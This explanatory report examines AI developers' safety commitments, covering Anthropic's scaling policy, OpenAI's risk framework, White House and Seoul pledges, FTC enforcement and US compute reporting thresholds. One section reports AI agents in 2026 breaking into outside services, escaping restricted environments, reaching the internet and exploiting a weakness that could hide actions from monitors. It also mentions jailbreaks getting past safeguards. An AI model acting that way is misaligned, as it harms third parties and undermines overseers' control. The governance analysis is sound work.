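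An AI Safety Level, or ASL, is a set of precautions that a model's abilities call for. ASL-1 covers systems that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to offer much beyond what a search engine could. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

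Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mostly security against the theft of weights, had to be ready before the company trained a model at that level. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used it. For ASL-3, the weights had to be secure enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and even a state could do so only at significant expense. The company also could not deploy the model if expert red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, could get anything from it that would significantly help a user cause a catastrophe.

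Anthropic would test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute adjusts for better methods: if a new technique halves the operations needed for a given result, a run of unchanged size counts as twice as large. To leave a margin, the company aimed to set its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Call that dangerous amount D. In the worst case, a model shows no warning sign just below D/6, and the next test comes after a fourfold increase:

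4 × D/6 ≈ 0.67D

If the tests worked, training would therefore stop about a third short of the danger. But nobody knew the value of D, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was impossible to put a firm upper limit on a model's abilities. Testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one.

When a test did trigger, the company had to follow a set procedure:

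1. If the containment measures for the next level were ready, activate them and continue training.
2. If they weren't, pause training and investigate.
3. If the test turned out to have been too cautious, write a better one, update the policy and resume.
4. If the model was close to the next level, wait until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
5. If the model had already passed the next level, lock down the weights immediately and decide whether to delete them.

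Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A company that has committed to delivering a new model to investors by a certain date may be unable to pause, even if it has said it would.

Anthropic's own staff ran the tests, and an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company had set up to oversee it. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, and no outsider could declare a breach. Step 3 also let the company end a pause by deciding that its test had been wrong, though the board would have had to approve the new text.

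### OpenAI's risk scores

OpenAI published its version on 18 December. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company tracks four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It scores each as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. The highest score after safeguards determines what the company may do:

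| Highest score after safeguards | Release | Further development |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Allowed | Allowed |
| High | Barred | Allowed |
| Critical | Barred | Barred, except for work that improves safety |

In cybersecurity, a model would reach the high level if it could break into well-defended targets without human help when given a detailed strategy. It would reach the critical level if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal, or find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in any software. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled, or about twice for every fourfold increase, which was Anthropic's testing interval.

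The rules depend on a model's score after safeguards, so OpenAI could lift a bar on release by improving the safeguards or by restricting the model to trusted customers. That is sensible, since a dangerous ability behind strong protection may do little harm. But compliance then depends on OpenAI's own estimate of how well the protection works, and OpenAI wants to release the product.

OpenAI's Preparedness team ran the tests and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which advised the company's leadership. The chief executive, or a person he chose, made the final decision and could do so without the group. OpenAI wrote that the group could not "filibuster". The framework provided for independent audits, but at intervals set by the group or when the leadership or the board requested them.

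The framework also allowed the board to overrule OpenAI's leadership. A month before the framework was published, the board had dismissed Altman, and within five days the company had agreed to reinstate him with a largely new board. That gave outsiders reason to doubt that the directors would stop a training run against the chief executive's wishes.

### How the promises changed

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 required ASL-3 safeguards, so it activated them as a precaution and released the model. The procedure worked without a pause because the safeguards were ready. This is probably the best evidence in favour of the 2023 policy, because a deadline the company had set itself made it build protections it might otherwise have put off.

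A month earlier, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had reduced the framework's four levels to two, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision. The company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

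Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it gave up its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In late 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* had called that promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy. Anthropic now argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

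The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone, but will follow them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles a pausing agreement that nobody has signed yet. The company has replaced its old promise with public safety goals that are "not hard commitments" and a published report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

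Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some outsiders now considered companies' safety commitments worthless, and asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change, arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

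Karnofsky is right about the power to revise, but the warning in the 2023 version was much narrower than he suggests. Anthropic wrote that it might loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Ordinary commercial competition is not that kind of emergency. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", but competitors were already doing that when Anthropic made the promise in September 2023.

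The company's argument still has merit, but it reveals a weakness in how the promise was designed. The promise was unconditional, even though one company could not solve the problem alone, so it was always likely to come under the most pressure just as keeping it was about to require real sacrifice.

Other developers had copied the format. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven more companies with similar frameworks and traces the frameworks' influence on laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic strengthened its oversight somewhat after February. From April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of a risk report and had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of the changes. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, its fourth revision in less than five months.

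### The pauses of August and September 2026

Both companies then paused. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July 2026, the company first stopped some research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. It later acknowledged that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays".

On 18 August the company announced that it had also stopped, for two weeks, some reinforcement learning on models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued while the largest planned reinforcement-learning work stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

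At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time halting the training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the decision to different incidents, in which agents had probed government websites. After halting the training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems.

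Those agents did escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than having found no route at all.

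The public learned of the restart on 23 October, after a delay twice as long as the pause itself. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that test AI systems for safety, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR grew out of the team at the Alignment Research Center that had helped Anthropic write its 2023 policy.

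### Did the promises cause the pauses?

OpenAI's August hold is the strongest case for crediting the 2023 promises. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the hold to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the framework, a company should stop developing such a model until it has sufficient safeguards. The 2023 version included a worked example in which OpenAI forecasts a critical cybersecurity risk and halts training.

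OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had an obvious interest in presenting them that way. The breach and the test result came within a few weeks of each other, so outsiders can't tell whether the test result alone would have led to the measures.

The promises don't explain the other pauses well. OpenAI attributed the September pause to an escape. Anthropic paused six months after dropping its unconditional promise, so that promise can't have caused the pause. Both companies had strong reasons to act even without a framework, since their agents had broken into other organisations' computers and they could expect lawsuits, official investigations and anxious customers if it happened again.

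In 2023 both companies promised to find warning signs before a model could do serious harm. Anthropic listed a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" among the risks its containment measures should address. But in 2026 the companies paused only after the agents had escaped. Pausing after an escape can limit a repeat, but it can't protect against harm that is irreversible the first time.

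The pauses were also short. If the largest training run grows four- to fivefold a year, it grows by only 4 to 5% in 11 days, compared with 100% or slightly more in six months. OpenAI chose when to stop, what to exempt and when it was safe to continue. Its competitors didn't have to wait, so the episode doesn't refute Anthropic's argument that a long pause by one company would mainly help the others.

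In 2023 the companies would not say how a slowdown might happen. Three years later OpenAI had halted its most advanced training twice, searched for flaws and started again, and it remained a leading developer. This weakens the claim that a leading developer can't stop at all without losing its place. It doesn't show whether OpenAI could stop for six months, and the company's complaint about cost after a few weeks suggests that it wouldn't do so willingly.

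Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the subject of coordination on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote that Amodei was right. Evaluators could supply some of the verification missing in 2023, but the companies' pledges did not limit how fast they would train their models.

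## Voluntary commitments to governments

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own scaling policy and decided alone when to change it. In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven rival companies to make the same promises to the US government on the same day, which made those promises a little harder to abandon than a company's own policy. Other governments copied the format within months, and the White House was still using it three years later.

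### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. The administration was already drafting an executive order and planned to seek legislation, according to the fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The commitments were meant to cover the gap until those measures were in place. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) described them as an immediate way to address risks ahead of a longer push for laws.

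The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. **Red-teaming.** Test models internally and with outside experts for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattack skills, control of physical systems, self-copying and bias.
2. **Information sharing.** Set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards and news of dangerous capabilities.
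3. **Model weights.** Treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who need it, and run a programme to detect insider threats.
4. **Outside reports of flaws.** Offer bounties or prizes to people who find weaknesses.
5. **Watermarks.** Mark AI-generated audio and images, and provide tools to recognise them.
6. **Public reports.** Publish each significant new model's capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and effects on society.
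7. **Research on societal risks.** Study bias, discrimination and privacy.
8. **Society's greatest challenges.** Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are specific enough to check, such as having a programme for detecting insider threats. It is much harder to tell whether a company has failed to prioritise research on societal risks. In Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a lawyer at the firm observed that some of the promises described practices already common among the signatories, and that none seemed to cover training data.

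The commitment to protect model weights covered only unreleased ones. Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama 2 model three days earlier, could therefore sign without changing its plans. Under the terms in the fact sheet, companies were to release weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. The commitments thus guarded against theft but left deliberate release to each company, even though the release of weights was the clearest case of irreversible harm.

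Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The commitments therefore did not require the companies to test or report on any model people were already using in July 2023.

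It was also unclear what "current" meant in the commitments. If it meant July 2023, the commitments would cover every later model more capable than GPT-4, including a great many by 2026. If it meant the time of each model's release, they would cover only a model that was more capable than all its rivals when it came out. Neither reading covered Inflection-2, which Inflection presented in November 2023 as the second most capable language model in the world.

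Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), again presented the promises as steps to take while the administration worked on regulation. The text they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compared a new model with the same company's previous best instead of the industry's. This was a sensible change, because a company such as Salesforce might never build the industry's best model and would otherwise have promised very little.

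Unlike the July version, the September text required companies to give significant attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A developer usually has to run some tests to find out which dangers are relevant. The new text did not make clear whether it replaced the July version for the first seven companies.

In both versions, the companies said they intended their promises "to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The documents did not specify whose regulations, so a company could argue that a Californian or European law had released it. Congress passed no equivalent law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 overlapped with some of the promises, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The promises formally remained in place because no one had withdrawn them.

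### The Federal Trade Commission route

The commitments specify no enforcer or penalty. O'Brien and Miller noted that some called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. But lawyers quickly identified Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, as one way to enforce them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* explained that a company that breaks a public promise might be deceiving its customers.

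The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, would have to prove three things. The FTC (1983) set them out in a policy statement on deception:

1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead consumers. The agency need not show that anyone was actually misled.
2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably. The agency looks at the overall impression, so fine print may not rescue a misleading headline.
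3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did. The agency presumes this for express claims and for claims about safety.

The FTC could probably win a case against a company that announced a programme to detect insider threats but had never built one. The agency could find the statement on the company's website and demand internal records to show that it was false. Because the claim was express, the agency would presume that it mattered, even though few people choose a chatbot for the security of its weights.

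If a company promised to prioritise research on societal risks and then spent almost nothing on it, the FTC would have to decide how much was enough, because the commitments give no figure. Kelley Drye's lawyer replied to this kind of objection that the agency judges a promise by what an ordinary consumer would understand, not by what a contract lawyer could defend. That standard helps the FTC when a company has hidden an exception in its wording, but much less when the promise had little content. The FTC also generally does not pursue exaggerations that consumers don't take seriously.

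Kelley Drye also cited as a precedent the FTC's numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Many of those companies had never obtained the certification they advertised or had let it lapse, which officials could confirm by checking a list. Officials had no such list for checking whether a company had adequately red-teamed its models.

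The penalty is also weak. For a first deceptive statement, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order. State attorneys general have nearly identical powers, so they could act if the FTC does not. Precise promises are easier to sue over, which gives a cautious company a reason to keep its promises vague.

A Kelley Drye lawyer predicted that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the commitments, but it has not done so in any known case. Its earlier AI initiatives largely concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. The policy statement it proposed in 2026 dealt instead with companies that steer a model's answers towards undisclosed ideological or other goals. Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that the agency had moved away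 from treating AI tools as a problem in themselves and was concentrating on concrete misrepresentations. Under that approach, the FTC could pursue a false statement about safety testing if it chose to investigate.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). A senior official said in ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the investigation concerned allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, and could lead to formal demands for information. Keith (2026) reported the next day, in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. The investigation may cover the promises of 2023,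 but the FTC had not publicly connected the two.

### What the companies could show for it

No official was tracking whether companies kept their commitments, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They assessed the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence published by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. News reports and leaks did not count.

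The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft within about ten points of it. Apple had the lowest at 13%, though it had been a signatory for less than six months. The averages for the separate commitments are harder to take at face value:

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | 92% | Companies without audio or image models got the points automatically; the seven with such models averaged 84% |
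| Public reports | 64% | All 16 described their models' capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 belonged to a government-run consortium; only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
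| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The figure for model weights has a complication. With three indicators and 16 companies, there were 48 points available, and 17% corresponds to eight of them. A more detailed table in the same paper also gives Palantir all three points:

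8/48 ≈ 17% and 11/48 ≈ 23%

By that count, ten companies scored zero instead of eleven. Either way, most signatories had published no evidence that they were protecting the files most relevant to irreversible harm.

A zero could mean that a company had failed to act, or that it had acted without disclosing it. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything, and describing security in detail can help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, but pointed out that at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so companies could disclose something useful. For companies that largely don't develop models, a zero might also mean that the promise hardly applied to them.

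A point could be as uninformative as a zero. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the text of the commitments set no standard for what was enough. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scoring itself also shows how vague the promises were. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363, or 76%. Two people awarding points at random, each to 53% of the combinations, would agree about half the time:

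0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50

The two scorers' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect before all four authors settled the differences. Wang and colleagues named ambiguous wording as a core reason. A company can easily believe it has kept a promise if two researchers with the same documents often disagree about whether it has.

The scores can't show whether the promises changed companies' behavior, because the study had neither scores from before July 2023 nor a comparable group of companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 42.5%. Wang and colleagues thought the difference might arise because the commitments better matched what the first group already did. OpenAI, for example, had brought in more than 50 outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it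 would use such experts.

After one year, *MIT Technology Review* had asked the first seven companies what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues found the magazine's conclusions similar to their own: the companies had made progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but there was less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Inflection, which didn't respond, had lost two of its three founders and most of its staff to Microsoft a few months earlier. This shows another limit of company promises: they don't follow the people who build the models when those people change employers.

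Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise about the goal and what would count as meeting it, suit the signatory's role in the supply chain, and let the public verify what companies have done. They cited an Anthropic web page that matched each of the company's commitments to its actions as a good example of disclosure. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. The company said it still stood by them, but outsiders had lost a convenient way to check whether it was meeting them.

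### Canada, the G7 and Bletchley

The White House designed the commitments partly for use in other countries. It consulted 20 governments before July, and wanted the commitments to support both Japan's work on AI through the G7 and the summit that Britain was planning.

Canada published a voluntary code for developers and managers of generative AI on 27 September. It distinguished between organisations that build a system and those that run one, and included more commitments for both when the system was available to the public. This approach was much closer to what Wang and colleagues later recommended than a single list of commitments for everyone would have been. The first signatories were mostly Canadian companies, such as Cohere and BlackBerry, so the code applied to few frontier developers.

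The code was also explicitly a bridge to a particular law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, then before the Canadian parliament. The bill died when parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Canada had named the replacement for its interim measure far more clearly than the United States had, and it still ended up with only the interim measure. (The EU's AI Pact, a later set of voluntary pledges, at least led up to a law that legislators had already passed.)

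The G7 countries published their code of conduct on 30 October, as part of the Hiroshima process. Its 11 actions included testing before release, reporting incidents, securing model weights and marking AI-generated content. Companies did not sign it as they had signed the American list, Wang and colleagues noted, so at first it was hard to tell which companies had committed to it. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, started a reporting system in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code. About 20 organisations published answers that spring. These answers supplied some of the kind of information whose absence had made the American promises hard to score, but the companies wrote them and the OECD did not audit them.

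Two days after the G7 code came out, governments met at Bletchley Park in England. In the Bletchley Declaration, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. The declaration imposed no duties on companies.

The more practical result came on the second day, in a smaller meeting without China. Ten countries, the EU and leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. This went further than the White House commitments, which let companies choose their own testers. But the agreement was only a statement by the British chair. It did not define access or specify how long before release testing should begin and what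 would happen if a company refused.

### How the testing worked

Britain turned a government taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States created an institute of the same name within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither institute had the power to require a developer to hand over a model.

The first results were poor. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the British institute test a model before release. One of Anthropic's founders told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. One practical reason is that developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so testers get either an unfinished version or very little time. Testers may also want a version without safeguards to find out what the model could do if misused, and that is the version developers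 are most reluctant to share.

In May the British institute published tests of five leading models already available to the public, without naming them. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Customers could learn from the report that the problem was widespread, but not which companies to avoid.

Government access to models improved in the summer of 2024. Anthropic gave the UK AI Safety Institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. In Wang and colleagues' study, these agreements earned the two companies their points for sharing information with government.

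The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. They measured the models' biological knowledge and their ability to carry out cyberattacks and write software, and compared them with earlier models. They also tested Claude's safeguards, which the American testers got past in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks.

The institutes published their report on Claude four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and their report on o1 about two weeks after its release. They stressed that they had limited time and resources and were not certifying either model as safe. Each developer got an independent opinion before launch and decided what to do with it, and the public learned the results afterwards. This testing is useful, especially if the developer fixes the problems testers find, but it gives the government no say over the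 release.

Google's record shows how easily a company could leave the arrangement without openly breaking it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and published the first safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its international commitments. Google told *Time* that it was honouring them, but said it had shared the model with the British institute only after release. Nobody at Bletchley had settled whether making an experimental model publicly available counted as a release, so both sides could claim to be right.

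The British and American institutes both survived changes of government and were renamed in 2025, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation respectively. They continued to test models that companies were willing to provide. Evidence to 2025 suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI, after a slow start, largely did what they had agreed at Bletchley. For most other developers, there is little public evidence that they did.

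### Seoul's thresholds and deadline

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a more carefully drafted promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China, making this the first such list with a truly international membership.

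Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The Seoul commitments were in effect a request that the rest of the industry write scaling policies like those Anthropic and OpenAI had already written for themselves.

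The Seoul commitments fixed two faults of the 2023 list. They set a deadline, so anyone could see which companies had missed it, and they called for a written framework that could be compared with each company's behaviour. Several signatories missed the deadline, and xAI had only a draft by the time of the Paris summit. About a dozen companies eventually had frameworks, although nobody can say how many wrote them because of Seoul.

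The companies still chose the thresholds and could change them. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and gave up its unconditional promise to pause, the Seoul text gave no other signatory or government a way to object. The transparency promises also had many exceptions. A company had to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part in its risk assessments, so it could comply by saying that they took no part. Like the White House list, the Seoul commitments contained no penalty.

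### Testing and auditing in 2026

The Trump administration returned to the same approach in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 provided for a federal framework for voluntary testing. The order gave testing a firmer official basis than the chair's statement at Bletchley. It did not solve the problem Politico had described two years earlier, because a developer can still decline to take part and a later president can revoke the order.

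On 29 September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The one-page text has four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

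1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
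4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and oversees the repairs.

The Accord's most useful change from the 2023 commitments is that its controls apply during training. The July 2023 list concentrated on testing before public release, but the agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did so during tests and research. The Accord also gives the auditor a formal role and requires a board member to read the auditor's reports. In 2023 the companies promised to use outside experts, but not that anyone senior would hear from them.

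The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do, so a weak safeguard that works as designed would pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

In some ways the Accord is a step back from the 2023 commitments. None of its four layers requires a company to publish anything, so Wang and colleagues would have even less to score than in 2024. It has no specific promise about model weights or watermarks, and sharing information with the government is not one of its layers. It also covers fewer companies. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did executives from Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs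 met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

The Accord is also less closely tied to later law than the 2023 promises were. In 2023 the White House called those promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The Accord's signatories agreed only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". ABC News reported that when Trump was asked whether the agreement was binding, he said "morally". He was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain how it would work.

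The FTC's power over deceptive statements applies to the Accord as it did to the earlier promises. Two of the new promises, to have an independent auditor and an independent board committee overseeing safeguards, would be easier to test because a company either has these or doesn't. If a company falsely claimed to have one, the agency would have much the same kind of case that it brought against companies falsely claiming to belong to Privacy Shield. It would have a much harder time with a company that had hired an undemanding auditor.

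## The US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations

In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would share information about the risks of their models, but each could decide how much to share. On 30 October President Biden made some of this reporting compulsory for the largest training runs. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set the main threshold at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order about a year after the duty to report began, but California and New York put the same threshold into their own laws.

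### Who had to report, and what

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from model developers and from owners of large computing clusters. A developer had to report, and keep reporting:

- its current and planned training of "dual-use foundation models", including how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they were kept secure
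- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the results

Any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards for users does not exempt a model. Like the definition of a frontier model that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed in July, this one depends on abilities that nobody can measure until the model exists.

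The order therefore used numerical thresholds until the Commerce Department could work out better technical conditions. It required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. It also required reports on any computing cluster whose machines sat in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. The numbers were temporary even within this interim measure. The Secretary of Commerce had to update them regularly and could replace them without going back to the president.

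The order did not require companies to run red-team tests, only to report the results of any they ran. At first this covered tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, expected the requirement to push companies into testing anyway, since an empty report would look irresponsible. That is plausible for a company that cares what the government thinks of it. Section 4.2 gave officials no power to stop a training run, however alarming the report.

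A president needs statutory authority to impose duties on private companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies about the country's industrial base. AI developers were therefore legally answering a compulsory industrial survey, and anyone who wilfully refuses one faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives might take the risk of prison more seriously.

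Critics argued that Congress had passed the act to secure military supplies and that Biden was stretching it to supervise a civilian technology. The order presented the reports as a way to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

### What the thresholds caught

The thresholds for clusters and models fit together. A cluster that just met the threshold and ran at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in under two weeks:

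10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Training runs reach perhaps 40% of a cluster's theoretical speed. At that rate, the smallest cluster that had to be reported under the order would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model. A developer with a cluster a tenth as large could train such a model in about 290 days, and would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

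Officials could also check the two kinds of report against each other. A cluster at the threshold performs about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% of full speed. If its owner reported no large training run, officials could ask how the machines had been used, though they might have been used to answer customers' questions.

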